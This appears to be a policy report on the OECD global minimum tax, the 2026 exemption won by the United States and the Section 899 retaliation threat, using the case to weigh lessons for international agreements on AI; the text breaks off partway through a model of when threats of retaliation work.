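# What the US exemption from the global minimum tax shows about international agreements on AI

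## The 2021 minimum tax agreement and the American exemption

The global minimum tax, also known as Pillar Two, is a set of internationally agreed rules meant to tax large multinational groups at 15% or more in every country where they operate. Members of the Inclusive Framework, a body of about 147 countries and jurisdictions that works through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), settled the outline in October 2021, and the first national laws took effect in 2024. The United States helped negotiate the agreement under President Biden but never wrote it into law, and President Trump rejected it in January 2025. A year later the Inclusive Framework exempted American groups from two of the three rules used to collect the tax. American groups still owe the domestic top-up tax, which a country charges on profits earned within its borders.

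The agreement arose because multinational groups have considerable choice about where they report their profit. A subsidiary in a zero-tax country can own the group's patents or software and charge the other subsidiaries for using them. Those payments reduce taxable profit in countries with ordinary tax rates and move it to the zero-tax country. Governments that want to keep the investment then cut their own rates or offer incentives. Manal Corwin, who runs the OECD's tax centre, calls this a collective action problem in her preface to the OECD's *Minimum Tax Implementation Handbook (Pillar Two)* (2023). A 15% minimum gives countries much less reason to undercut each other, because a zero rate no longer saves a group much when another government collects the difference.

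### How a group works out what it owes

The rules cover groups that operate in more than one country and had revenue of €750 million or more in at least two of the previous four years. The threshold spares smaller firms the paperwork but excludes little revenue, since the OECD estimates that groups above it control about 90% of corporate revenues.

A group in scope does a separate calculation for each country. It adds up the profits of all its entities there, with its financial accounts as the starting point, adds up the income taxes on those profits, and divides taxes by profits to get an effective rate. If the rate comes out below 15%, the group owes a top-up tax, the extra tax that raises the rate to 15%:

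top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − substance exclusion)

The substance exclusion is an allowance for real activity in a country. After the first ten years, when the percentages are higher, it equals 5% of the group's payroll there plus 5% of the book value of its tangible assets there. The remaining profit is called excess profit. In one of the handbook's examples, a group has a profit of 100, an effective rate of 10% and an exclusion of 25, so it pays 5% of 75, or 3.75. A subsidiary with many engineers and a lot of machinery may therefore owe little or nothing even at a low tax rate, while one that holds patents and has no employees pays on all its profit.

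The tax is calculated separately for each country, so a group cannot use high taxes in one country to offset low taxes in another. A group that pays 25% in Germany and nothing in a tax haven still owes top-up tax on its profits in the haven.

### Who collects it

Several governments might want to collect the same top-up tax, so the negotiators put them in a queue.

The country where the low-taxed profit arose has the first right to collect the top-up tax. It can do this through a domestic top-up tax (a "qualified domestic minimum top-up tax", or QDMTT), which normally leaves nothing for other countries to collect. The multinational group should be no worse off, since it would otherwise have paid the same amount to another government.

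If that country has no domestic top-up tax, the parent company's country can collect the tax under the income inclusion rule. A French parent with a subsidiary in a zero-tax country would pay the top-up tax to France. If the group's home country has no income inclusion rule, the next holding company down the ownership chain that is based in a country with the rule pays the tax there.

The undertaxed profits rule applies last. It lets the other countries where the group operates collect any remaining top-up tax, for instance by refusing deductions to the group's local companies. Those countries divide the amount in proportion to the group's employees and tangible assets in each. The OECD calls this rule a backstop, a rule that lets others collect or enforce when one country does not.

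The undertaxed profits rule drew the most American objections. It can apply to low-taxed profit in a parent company's home country, so in principle Australia or South Korea could collect tax on what an American company earned in America. Some see this as a violation of US sovereignty, the economist Jane Gravelle reports in *Enforcement of Remedies Against Unfair Foreign Taxes in H.R. 1* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

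The objection was mostly about taxation that had not happened yet. A transitional relief exempted a group's home-country profits from the undertaxed profits rule if the country's corporate tax rate was at least 20% (the US federal rate is 21%). That relief covered fiscal years beginning up to the end of 2025, and the American exemption replaced it from 1 January 2026. The relief did not cover the low-taxed foreign profits of American groups, which other countries could tax from 2024 through an intermediate holding company and from 2025 under the undertaxed profits rule.

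### A common approach, without Congress

The OECD's *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges* (2021) gave the rules the status of a "common approach". Members did not have to adopt the rules, but any that did had to follow the agreed template. Even those that joined the agreement without adopting the rules accepted that other members would apply them, in the agreed order. By 4 November 2021, 137 members had joined the agreement and a few had not.

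So the tax needed neither a treaty nor a law in every country. The OECD explains in its *FAQs on Model GloBE Rules* (2025) that adoption by a critical mass of countries would be enough, because the rules that apply later pick up what the earlier ones miss. If a government declined to legislate, other governments could collect the tax from its companies instead.

The other half of the 2021 deal, Pillar One, had no such protection against a holdout. It would have let the countries where a company's customers are tax a quarter of its profit above a 10% margin, for groups with turnover above €20 billion. Unlike the minimum tax, Pillar One depended on a multilateral treaty, which was due to take effect in 2023. In June 2025 Gravelle judged that Pillar One would probably not take effect without US agreement. Meanwhile, a number of countries charge digital services taxes, which are national taxes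 on the revenue that large digital companies earn from their users. The treaty would have abolished these taxes.

Janet Yellen, Biden's Treasury Secretary, agreed to the deal in October 2021, according to the Reuters article *Trump effectively pulls US out of global corporate tax deal*. But a Treasury Secretary cannot change American tax law, and Congress never enacted the rules. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the country "has not adopted any element of Pillar 2".

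Before the 2021 agreement, the United States already had its own minimum tax on the foreign income of American groups' subsidiaries, known as GILTI (for "global intangible low-taxed income"). Unlike the 2021 rules, GILTI pools a group's foreign income, losses and creditable taxes across countries, so tax paid in a high-rate country can make up for untaxed income in a haven. In the 2021 statement, members promised only to consider the conditions under which GILTI could co-exist with the new rules.

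At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives in the 118th Congress (2023–24), one critic complained about that gap, saying the OECD had "failed to recognize our pioneering Global Minimum Tax". The complaint has some merit, since the United States had taxed the foreign profits of its companies before most of its partners had any comparable rule. But a pooled tax lets a company offset low taxes in one country with high taxes in another, which the country-by-country calculation is designed to prevent.

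### From refusal to exemption

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed a memorandum on the agreement, which the Federal Register published as *The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (2025). He instructed his officials to notify the OECD that the previous administration's commitments had "no force or effect" in the United States unless Congress adopted them. This changed very little legally, because Congress had not adopted any of them. More consequentially, he also instructed the Treasury to look for foreign taxes that were extraterritorial or fell disproportionately on American companies, and to give him a list of "protective measures" within 60 days.

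House Republicans drafted one such measure, Section 899 of the tax bill that the House passed on 22 May 2025. Known on Wall Street as the "revenge tax", it would have raised US taxes on investors and companies from countries with an undertaxed profits rule, a digital services tax or certain other taxes that Washington considered unfair. These countries included the EU's members, Britain, Australia and South Korea. According to Gravelle, the extra tax would have started at 5 percentage points and risen by 5 points a year to a maximum of 20. It would have applied to dividends, royalties, some interest and the profits of businesses operating in the United States. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the measure would raise $116 billion over ten years, though the annual gains would shrink and become losses towards the end.

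Section 899 never became law. On 26 June 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding with the other G7 countries and asked Congress to drop the section, and the chairs of both tax committees quickly agreed, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Treasury Deal Kills 'Revenge Tax' That Spooked Wall Street* (2025). Under the terms in the G7's statement of 28 June, American groups would be fully exempt from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule on both domestic and foreign profits. In return, the terms included a commitment to address any substantial risk of profit shifting or unfair competition and, for all companies, simpler paperwork and more favourable treatment of some tax credits. The G7 also described the removal of Section 899 as "crucial" to the understanding, though it is hard to establish how far the threat produced the concession, even though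 one followed the other. Trump signed the tax act on 4 July without Section 899 and with an amended GILTI, as EY's *Changes to GILTI, FDII and BEAT* (2025) records.

The G7 could not rewrite the rules on its own, and talks in the Inclusive Framework continued for another six months. In December Bessent was still urging "all remaining holdouts" to agree. EY's note of 19 December 2025 cites press reports that three EU countries had just withdrawn their objections. The members approved the package on 5 January 2026, and the OECD announced that all 147 had agreed in *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*.

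### What the package removed and what it kept

The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) sets out the central provision, the side-by-side safe harbour, which this report calls the side-by-side exemption. A group whose ultimate parent is in an approved country can elect to use it for fiscal years that begin on or after 1 January 2026. The group's top-up tax under the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule then counts as zero everywhere. This covers its domestic and foreign profits, its share of joint ventures, and any intermediate holding company that another country might otherwise have taxed. Countries with those rules must write the exemption into their own law, and the Inclusive Framework expects countries that do so late to backdate it.

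Even with the exemption, every group, American or not, owes domestic top-up tax in each country that charges one. A country cannot exempt American groups from its tax without losing the tax's "qualified" status, which requires it to apply to all groups alike, whether or not they use the exemption. Groups with headquarters in countries without approval remain subject to all three rules, even on what they earn inside the United States. A Korean company, for example, is still subject to them on the profits of a low-taxed American subsidiary.

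On paper the exemption is open to any country that meets a set of tests:

- **At home**, the country needs a corporate tax rate of at least 20% and a minimum tax of at least 15%, based on companies' financial accounts, that reaches a substantial part of large groups' income. There must also be no "material risk" that groups with headquarters there pay less than 15% on their domestic profits overall.
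- **Abroad**, the country must tax the foreign income of its companies whether or not their subsidiaries pay it out, and must have mechanisms against profit shifting. Again there must be no material risk of an overall rate below 15%.
- **In dealing with other countries' taxes**, it must give credit for foreign domestic top-up taxes on the same terms as for other foreign taxes.

The country must also have enacted these laws before 2026, although others can apply for assessment in 2027 or 2028. A lesser exemption is available to countries whose existing laws pass only the domestic tests. Its only effect is to protect a group's home profits from the undertaxed profits rule.

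The word "overall" makes the eligibility tests looser than the ordinary rules, which require each group to reach 15% in each country. The Inclusive Framework applies the tests to a country's tax system in the aggregate and over time, not to each group separately, so a pooled tax like GILTI can pass. The FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns against tax avoidance, argues that the criteria "precisely mirror the U.S. status quo". The timing supports this claim, since the G7 had promised the exemption specifically to American groups six months before the tests appeared. So does the list of approved countries, which includes only the United States, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* and the accounting firm RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*.

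The package also commits the members to finish a review, called a "stocktake", by 2029. They will look at how many countries have domestic top-up taxes, whether the exemption gives some groups a material competitive advantage, and whether companies are restructuring to exploit it. The OECD's examples of warning signs are companies moving their headquarters and a marked rise in profits in low-tax countries that lack a domestic top-up tax. The members have promised to act if they find substantial risks, but they have not settled how, and in January 2026 they had yet to agree on the procedure for the review.

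### One group, €100 million and a zero-tax country

Suppose an American group has a subsidiary in a country with no corporate income tax. The subsidiary owns some software, employs nobody there and earns €100 million. Because it has no payroll or tangible assets, it gets no substance exclusion, and the whole €100 million is excess profit. Its effective tax rate is zero, so the top-up tax is the full 15%, or €15 million.

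| Does the zero-tax country have a domestic top-up tax? | Before the exemption (2025) | After the exemption (from 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The zero-tax country collects €15 million | The zero-tax country collects €15 million |
| No | Other countries collect up to €15 million | Nobody collects any top-up tax |

If the country has a domestic top-up tax, the exemption changes nothing, because the country has first claim on the top-up and collects €15 million in both years.

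If the subsidiary's country has no domestic top-up tax, the outcome depends on the year. In 2025 the right to collect passes to the parent's country, but the United States has no income inclusion rule. If the American parent owns the subsidiary through a holding company in Ireland, Ireland collects the tax under its own income inclusion rule. If the parent owns the subsidiary directly, the undertaxed profits rule applies and the countries that have adopted it share the tax. Suppose the group's staff and tangible assets in those countries are 60% in Britain and 40% in South Korea. Britain then gets €9 million and South Korea €6 million. From 2026 the top-up tax under both rules is zero, so Ireland, Britain and South Korea collect none in either case.

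The American minimum tax applies separately in all four cases, which is why the table uses the words "up to". Before 2026, US tax under GILTI counted towards the 15% when other countries worked out their share. If the US Treasury had charged €6 million on the subsidiary's profit, the effective rate would have been 6%, and Britain and South Korea would have had €9 million to divide instead of €15 million. US tax does not reduce the zero-tax country's own claim, because a domestic top-up tax is calculated without counting tax charged by the parent's country. Instead, the United States must credit the domestic top-up tax against its own tax.

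After 2026, the American tax is the only minimum tax left on the group's profits in a zero-tax country without a domestic top-up tax. The United States pools foreign income, so the tax on this €100 million depends on what the group earns and pays in tax elsewhere, and may well be less than €15 million. Most of the exemption's value to American companies, and most of its cost to other treasuries, therefore depends on how many low-tax countries adopt and keep a domestic top-up tax.

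### Why the case bears on AI

The United States, which refused the minimum tax, is also home to the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips. An international agreement to tax AI profits, control computing power or limit dangerous development would have to cover these firms, most directly through American law. If the United States will not legislate, other governments have much the same choices as the tax negotiators had. They can regulate American companies' activities within their own borders, or create backstop rules that cover what those companies do elsewhere.

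The United States resisted the backstop and accepted the territorial rule. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan* makes the same distinction, between American authority over the worldwide operations of American companies and other countries' authority over business within their own borders. This division may be tolerable for taxes, because each country can still tax the profits that arise at home, but it is much harder to accept for a dangerous AI system, which can affect people outside the country where a company trained it.

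## Three views of what the exemption shows

Most observers of the tax negotiations agree about what happened, but they disagree about what other governments should learn from the exemption for the next time they try to bind the country where the dominant companies are based.

On the veto view, the home country has a veto, so agreements of this kind last only while it consents. On the survival view, the agreement survived, with its members, local taxes and forum intact. Washington's defenders hold the consent view, that the United States did not defect because a deal cannot bind a country whose legislature never adopted it. In practice, people mix these views. One campaign group that calls the exemption a setback also thinks the tax survived it, and one of the fiercest American critics of the minimum tax considers the exemption a bad deal for the United States.

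### The veto view

The case begins with the backstop, the two rules for charging top-up tax when the country hosting a company's profits does not. The exemption removed both rules for American companies, so they now owe the tax only where the host country chooses to charge it.

The veto view adds two premises. The first is that the United States can do other governments more harm than the backstop is worth to them, so they will give it up under pressure. The second is that American policy can reverse at any election, so one administration's consent is a poor guide to the next one's. If all of this is right, an agreement that needs a backstop to reach American companies will last only as long as the US government tolerates it.

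The behaviour of the other governments gives this some support. While the details were still being negotiated, 28 countries criticised the plan, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD's 'Side-by-Side' Tax Deal for US Critiqued by 28 Countries*. They included Britain, France, Germany and Italy, which had accepted the idea as G7 members in June 2025. These four wanted more economic analysis from the United States, and there was wider concern that companies still subject to the tax would lose ground to American rivals. Despite their objections, the four agreed to the plan in January 2026.

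Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, points out in *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) that the EU also had a ready excuse to refuse. Changing EU tax law requires unanimity, and the EU's directive on the minimum tax treats the American system as incompatible with the agreed rules. Bruegel concludes that fear of American retaliation outweighed these objections.

Alex Cobham, who runs a campaign group against tax avoidance, calls the exemption "bending the knee" in the Tax Justice Network's *OECD collapse will lock in countries' tax losses to US firms*. Cobham says that for decades the United States has promised to join reforms if other countries water them down, then stepped aside after they delayed and weakened them. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), thought the 15% rate was too low but credited the 2021 deal with halting the race to cut taxes.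 Stiglitz accused the G7 countries of putting multinationals ahead of developing countries, smaller firms and their own citizens.

Adam Michel, director of tax policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, reaches nearly the same diagnosis and is pleased about it. Michel argues that tax rules that reach across borders to constrain other governments are "inherently unstable". Biden's officials lobbied hard abroad for the minimum tax, but it never won lasting support in Congress, and a new president with other priorities dropped it. Michel therefore thinks American politics is "far too unpredictable to anchor a global harmonization project", and he expects the tax to shrink into a mostly European exercise that burdens European companies.

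Cobham and Michel disagree about the remedy. Cobham wants governments to negotiate at the United Nations rather than the OECD. Talks on a UN tax convention are already under way without the United States. The Tax Justice Network's preferred rule would divide a multinational's worldwide profit according to where it does business, so a country with a quarter of the company's workforce and sales would tax a quarter of the profit. Michel expects the UN talks to fail for the same reasons as the OECD's, including weak enforcement, and would go back to domestic law and bilateral treaties. Some on Cobham's side are also pessimistic about the UN talks. MacroScan's *The G7 just gutted the Global Tax Deal*, an article from the Indian magazine *Frontline*, predicted that leading countries would now opt out of a UN convention.

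Michel thinks rules that reach into other countries are inherently unstable, whereas Cobham accuses governments of surrendering a right, which implies that they could have kept it. If Cobham is right, the United States has a veto only because other governments honour it, and a more determined group of them could make an agreement hold.

The veto was also partial, since German and Korean groups remain subject to all three rules. Cobham attributes just under a third of countries' losses from corporate tax abuse to American multinationals, and Michel cites an estimate that American groups earn more than 40% of the profits taxable under the agreement. These figures measure different things, but by either measure most of the problem lies outside the exemption. A similar exemption would weaken an agreement more if it covered a technology that American companies dominate more completely.

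### The survival view

The agreement came out rather well compared with what might have happened. In *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption* (2026), Tim Sarson, head of tax policy at the accounting firm KPMG, describes four ways it could have failed. Its major backers could have withdrawn. Other large economies could have demanded exemptions too. Tax havens could have stopped charging American groups the domestic top-up tax. Or new allowances for tax incentives could have made the 15% rate a minimum in name only.

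Sarson found that none of these had fully happened by January 2026. The eligibility tests make it hard for countries without an American-style minimum tax to claim an exemption. Tax havens cannot exempt only American groups from their minimum taxes, though a haven that depends mainly on American investment could still scrap its tax altogether. The incentives do dilute the minimum tax. Bruegel explains that countries may now grant certain tax breaks for real activity, up to 5.5% of payroll or depreciation or 1% of tangible assets, without lowering a group's effective rate under the minimum tax rules.

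The OECD ran the talks and, as one would expect, makes the same case with fewer reservations. It says the package preserves the gains made so far and protects every country's first claim to tax income generated in its territory, with domestic top-up taxes remaining "a primary mechanism" for doing so. Countries have also kept using the forum. In late October 2026 its members asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

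Jeff Goldstein, a former Biden administration official, argues in *Despite US exemptions, the show goes on for a global minimum corporate tax* (Atlantic Council, 2026) that American retaliation would have derailed the project without a compromise, leaving no minimum corporate tax. He thinks the compromise gives officials and companies time to get used to running the system, and lets governments later adjust a rate or close a gap without starting over.

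Margaret Kenney, a doctoral researcher in political science at Berkeley, looks at the American side. The Trump administration was leaving international organisations and preferred bilateral deals, so why did it negotiate this one through the OECD? In *Why a Populist Trump Administration Struck a Side Deal with the OECD* (2026), Kenney gives three reasons:

- **Retaliation was too costly.** By the start of 2026 the minimum tax was in effect in 62 countries and jurisdictions. Taxing investors from all of them would have hit a large majority of multinationals and encouraged them to pull investment out of the United States.
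- **Tax talks might have moved to the UN.** Poorer countries prefer the UN because it decides by majority, whereas the OECD needs unanimous consent. Washington opposes the move, and its representative walked out of a UN tax meeting in February 2025. Retaliation could have strengthened the campaign for it.
- **The United States already had a minimum tax.** The OECD had built on GILTI when it designed the 2021 rules, so it could justify the exemption as reliance on an existing American system. Kenney notes that agreements on bribery and illicit finance also won American participation by building on American law.

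Kenney finds this somewhat hopeful because it suggests that even an administration hostile to multilateral agreements will work within one when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

The explanation doesn't account for why other governments gave in to the threat of Section 899 if carrying it out would have hurt the United States so badly. They may have thought Washington would accept the damage, or they may have feared even a modest chance of the tax more than losing the backstop.

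Washington also had a simpler reason to negotiate, because leaving the deal gained American companies nothing. After Trump disowned it in January 2025, other countries could still collect top-up tax on those companies' foreign profits, and Washington needed those countries to switch off their own rules. This is good evidence that a backstop gives other countries some leverage over a government that refuses to join, although they used up most of that leverage in reaching the settlement.

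The exemption still constrains the United States to some degree, because it is conditional. Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, a brief for the FACT Coalition, warn that further cuts to American corporate taxes could put the exemption at risk. Michel makes the same point as a complaint in Bloomberg Tax's *US' Global Minimum Tax Carveout Is an Illusion of Sovereignty* (2026), where he argues that a future Congress that overhauled business taxes would risk exposing American companies to the undertaxed profits rule again. The FACT Coalition campaigns for the tax and Michel campaigns against it, but they agree that the United States accepted a constraint. How tight that constraint is depends on whether the other members would withdraw the exemption, which nobody has tested.

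Milin and Georges only partly hold the survival view. They call the exemption "a regrettable and unnecessary setback" and want Congress to adopt the international standard, but also write that "a somewhat diluted minimum standard is still a minimum standard". Pascal Saint-Amans, the OECD's former head of tax and the main architect of the deal, similarly said in Bloomberg Tax's *Global Minimum Tax in Limbo Following Bessent, G7 Agreement* (2025) that the understanding with the G7 did not kill the tax, but that unequal treatment would put the system under tension.

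That tension is the main reason to doubt that the agreement, which survived in 2026, will still be in place in 2030. H. David Rosenbloom, a former director of New York University's international tax programme, warns that favouring American groups invites other countries to abandon the consensus. Kimberly Clausing (2026), in *The future of US international corporate tax reform*, adds that the United States could lose too. If its absence undermines the agreement and governments start undercutting each other again, the advantage its companies won may prove illusory. The tax specialist Daniele Majorana, a sympathetic observer, has also wavered. In March, Majorana (2026) argued in *How pillar two survived political shock* that the agreement was flexible enough to achieve its goals. Later that year, *Will Pillar Two Prosper Despite the US Side-by-Side Arrangement?* (Majorana, 2026) concluded that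 the accommodation was permanent and that it entrenched fragmentation.

### The consent view

Arguments about vetoes and survival assume that the United States broke an agreement, or at least left one. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress say the United States had no agreement to break, because Congress had never acted on the commitments disclaimed in the January 2025 Federal Register memorandum. In their view, Biden's negotiators offered something they had no power to give, and other governments knew or should have known this.

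On this view, the refusal was not just Republican obstruction. Ron Estes, a Kansas Republican on the House tax committee, says in Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Deal Success Hinges on Implementation, Rep. Estes Says* (2026) that the OECD plan lacked enough Democratic support even when Democrats held the House, the Senate and the White House. Estes has a partisan interest, but it is undisputed that Congress declined to adopt the rules under both parties.

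The U.S. Treasury holds that the United States governs American companies worldwide, while other countries govern business within their own borders. The undertaxed profits rule violates that principle because it lets a country tax profit earned elsewhere.

The rule could also undo choices that Congress had made. If a research credit lowered a company's US tax rate to 12%, another government could collect the missing 3 percentage points, taking part of the benefit that Congress intended for the company. The US Treasury therefore lists protecting the research credit among the deal's achievements.

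Business groups accept much of this reasoning. Anne Gordon of the National Foreign Trade Council, which represents American companies abroad, argued in Bloomberg Tax's *Sovereignty Wins in OECD's Side-by-Side Global Minimum Tax Deal* (2025) that the arrangement could protect every country's tax sovereignty. Gordon added that many of the council's members owed little or no extra tax under the OECD system but spent millions of dollars on compliance. On the consent view, the domestic top-up tax lasted because it applies only within each country's borders, and negotiators who want a lasting agreement should build it from rules of that kind.

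The 2021 terms weaken the claim of "no defection". Even members that never adopted the rules had promised to let others apply them, as KPMG (2021) noted. The United States could have kept that promise by doing nothing, without a vote in Congress. Instead, House Republicans passed a bill to punish countries for applying one of the rules.

Defenders can answer that the promise was political, and that a president cannot oblige a successor, let alone Congress, to tolerate foreign taxes. That seems right as a matter of American law. But if such a promise expires with the administration that made it, other governments still face the problem the veto view describes, whether or not "defection" is a fair word for it.

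Cobham and Bessent both appeal to each country's right to tax business on its own territory, but they draw opposite conclusions. Under the undertaxed profits rule, a country collects tax from a company within its borders, but the amount depends on profit elsewhere. Bessent sees overreach because the profit is outside the collecting country, while Cobham sees a country taxing a local business. A government that made access to its market depend on how a company had trained its AI models abroad would face the same dispute.

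The US government may object even to rules that apply only within a country's own borders. In the memorandum, Trump objected both to extraterritorial taxes and to taxes that "disproportionately affect American companies". Digital services taxes fall on revenue from local users, but Estes still wants them dealt with. Almost any rule aimed at the largest technology companies will disproportionately affect American ones.

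The principle of legislative consent applies to other countries too. As the FACT Coalition pointed out in June 2025, a finance ministry's agreement to the exemption does not bind its parliament. Republican leaders seem aware of this. According to Grant Thornton's *Taxwriters cheer OECD Pillar 2 deal but will watch implementation* (2026), the chairs of both tax committees warned in January that they could revive retaliatory measures if other countries were slow to implement the deal. Britain planned to legislate, while the European Commission held that a notice it had issued was enough for all 27 member states. The Commission could argue this because the EU directive already refers to safe harbours agreed at the OECD, so the consent came in advance. The chairs' warning is harder to reconcile with the consent view, since it threatens other legislatures with a penalty for declining to adopt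 a deal their governments made.

### What would decide between them

The three views disagree partly over which half of the agreement to count. The United States won an exemption from the backstop, while the domestic top-up taxes continued. The views also make different factual claims, which evidence can help test.

**Did threats win the exemption?** In their June 2025 statement, the G7 governments cited the removal of Section 899, their analysis of the American and international minimum taxes, and the success of domestic top-up taxes. If Section 899 and the tariff threats around it were decisive, the veto view is stronger, because the United States can make similar threats against other agreements. If governments agreed mainly because domestic taxes already did most of what the rule they gave up was meant to do, the survival view is stronger, because they needed that rule less than before.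 Evidence that governments accepted the American objection in principle would support the consent view, but complaints from 28 countries suggest that many did not.

**Does what remains still bind American companies?** Bruegel counted 46 jurisdictions with a domestic top-up tax in January 2026, including most low-tax and no-tax ones. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect substantial windfalls from the minimum tax, but asks whether countries will now compete through tax incentives instead. If havens keep the taxes and the money, that favours the survival view. It also favours the consent view, because each country is taxing at home. If they repeal the taxes or hand the money back, the veto view looks stronger, since losing the backstop would have undermined the rest of the minimum tax.

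A future American tax cut could test the survival view against the consent view. If Congress cut taxes below the levels the eligibility tests require and the other members withdrew the exemption, it would be hard to argue that an agreement cannot constrain a country that never adopted it. If the other members instead left the exemption in place, that would be the best evidence yet for the veto view.

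Tax may be an unusually easy case, because a government can tax profits earned on its territory without waiting for other countries, and the United States already had a minimum tax that the others could recognise. The survival view extends beyond tax if agreements in other fields have usually kept working after the United States refused them, and the veto view does if those agreements have usually stopped working or their members have rewritten them to suit the United States. The consent view implies, more narrowly, that the agreements which last will be those that national legislatures adopted or that leave each country to regulate its own territory. An agreement that constrained American companies' conduct abroad for decades without a vote in Congress would count against it.

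## Whether threats of retaliation won the exemption

The veto view depends on the claim that other governments exempted American groups because Washington threatened to hurt them if they refused. The dates fit this claim. House Republicans unveiled Section 899 on 12 May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Would Retaliate Against ‘Unfair’ Foreign Taxes in Bill* (2025), and within seven weeks the G7 had agreed to the exemption. But Section 899 also covered digital services taxes, and coercion alone does not easily explain why most of the governments that gave way on the minimum tax kept those.

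### What Section 899 would have done

*Take 2* (Rolfes, Pepper and colleagues, 2025), a close reading of the House bill by four tax advisers at KPMG, describes the bill as meant to "take foreign multinationals and investors hostage" until their home governments changed course. A country became a target automatically if it applied an undertaxed profits rule, a digital services tax or a diverted profits tax (a British and Australian tax on profits that companies artificially moved abroad) to American companies. The Treasury could add other taxes to the list. By mid-May 2025, 30 countries had adopted the undertaxed profits rule.

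One part of the measure would have raised the US tax rate on American income received by investors in those countries by 5 percentage points a year, until it reached 50%. The US ordinarily taxes dividends paid abroad at 30%, but treaties typically cut this to 15%. The increases would have started from the treaty rate, so the tax on those dividends could have more than tripled. A French company with $100 million a year in American dividends would have paid $15 million under the treaty, $20 million in the first year of retaliation and $50 million from the seventh. Foreign governments, which usually pay nothing on such income, would have started at 35% unless a treaty protected them. The measure did not apply to bank deposits or most bonds, including US government debt.

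The other part applied to the American subsidiaries of foreign companies. An existing US tax limits deductions for payments to foreign affiliates, but it covers only large companies that make a lot of these payments. Section 899 removed both thresholds for companies from targeted countries, raised the rate from 10% to 12.5% and disallowed tax credits. Rolfes and colleagues noticed that, as a side effect, a foreign company that ran a factory in America and paid its parent for technology would have owed more, while one that imported finished goods could still deduct their cost.

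The threats of retaliation covered almost every major source of foreign investment in the United States. About 90% of existing foreign direct investment there comes from European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Remedies Against Unfair Foreign Taxes* (2026), and nearly all of them had at least one of the targeted taxes in spring 2025.

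The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the retaliatory tax would raise $116 billion in total. Annual revenue would rise to $31.8 billion in 2028, fall to almost nothing in 2032, and turn into losses of $4.8 billion in 2033 and $8.1 billion in 2034. The committee assumed that the targeted countries would keep their taxes, so the losses must come from investors restructuring, cutting back or leaving. Its staff expected the measure to drive foreign investors away from American markets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump ‘Revenge’ Tax to Cut Foreign Investment, Scorekeeper Says* (2025).

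EY (2025), in an analysis published by a lobby group for foreign companies' American subsidiaries, estimated that Section 899 would reduce US output by an average of $55 billion a year over the first decade and $100 billion a year in the long run. The lobby group had an obvious interest in the result, and EY itself called its estimates significantly uncertain. Even if they are right, $55 billion is a little under 0.2% of the American economy. That loss is not trivial, but an administration that had already chosen broad tariffs might well have accepted it.

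Still, American opposition was growing. The Investment Company Institute's *ICI Statement on Section 899* (2025), from the fund industry's trade body, asked the Senate to make the provision "more targeted". The Senate's version of 16 June was weaker. It would have raised $52 billion instead of $116 billion, it capped the increase for investors at 15 percentage points, and digital services taxes no longer triggered that increase. It also delayed the start until at least a year after enactment, as A&O Shearman's *Proposed Section 899* points out. Treasury Secretary Bessent therefore traded away a threat that his own side had already weakened. But dropping it also took revenue out of the tax bill that Republicans had counted on, a difficulty raised in Covington's *House and Senate Bills Propose New Retaliatory Tax Measure* (2025).

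### What Washington asked for and what it got

The G7 governments came close to admitting that the threat was part of the bargain when they called the removal of Section 899 "crucial" to their understanding. But they said the exemption was "in recognition of the existing U.S. minimum tax rules". They would probably have given a respectable reason like this whatever their motive, so the wording is weak evidence of why they agreed.

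A better test is to compare what Section 899 targeted with what Washington obtained. If the threat alone won the concessions, they should match its targets, but they match only in part. Section 899 targeted the undertaxed profits rule, and American groups won an exemption from it. The bill expressly excluded the income inclusion rule, yet American groups won an exemption from that too. The bill also targeted digital services taxes, but Canada was the only G7 country to give one up.

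The US Treasury also wanted countries to be free to count American tax first when they calculated their domestic top-up taxes. Section 899 did nothing to punish a refusal, and the January 2026 package did not include the change. That would have reduced what host countries collect, and according to ICRICT's *The US Threat to Global Tax Reform*, it was one of the main objections of the 28 countries that criticised the American plan. (ICRICT is a commission of economists and former officials who campaign for higher taxes on multinationals. Joseph Stiglitz, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman are members.)

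Governments conceded more than the threat of Section 899 required on the minimum tax, because they also switched off the income inclusion rule for American groups, but much less than it required on digital taxes. Section 899 was only one of several American threats, and the United States could use tariffs to punish any policy, which makes the survival of the digital taxes harder to explain.

### When a threat works

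A small model helps to sort this out. Suppose a country gains revenue *R* each year from a tax that Washington dislikes. If Washington retaliates, the country loses *L*. If the country puts the chance of retaliation at *p*, it should keep the tax when

*R* > *p* × *L*

The chance *p* depends partly on what retaliation would cost the United States, and that cost rises with the number of countries targeted. The Congressional Research Service explains that if the United States taxes investors from only some countries, investors from elsewhere can replace part of the lost capital. They can replace nearly all of it if the target is one small country, but few other investors remain if the targets supply most foreign investment in the United States.

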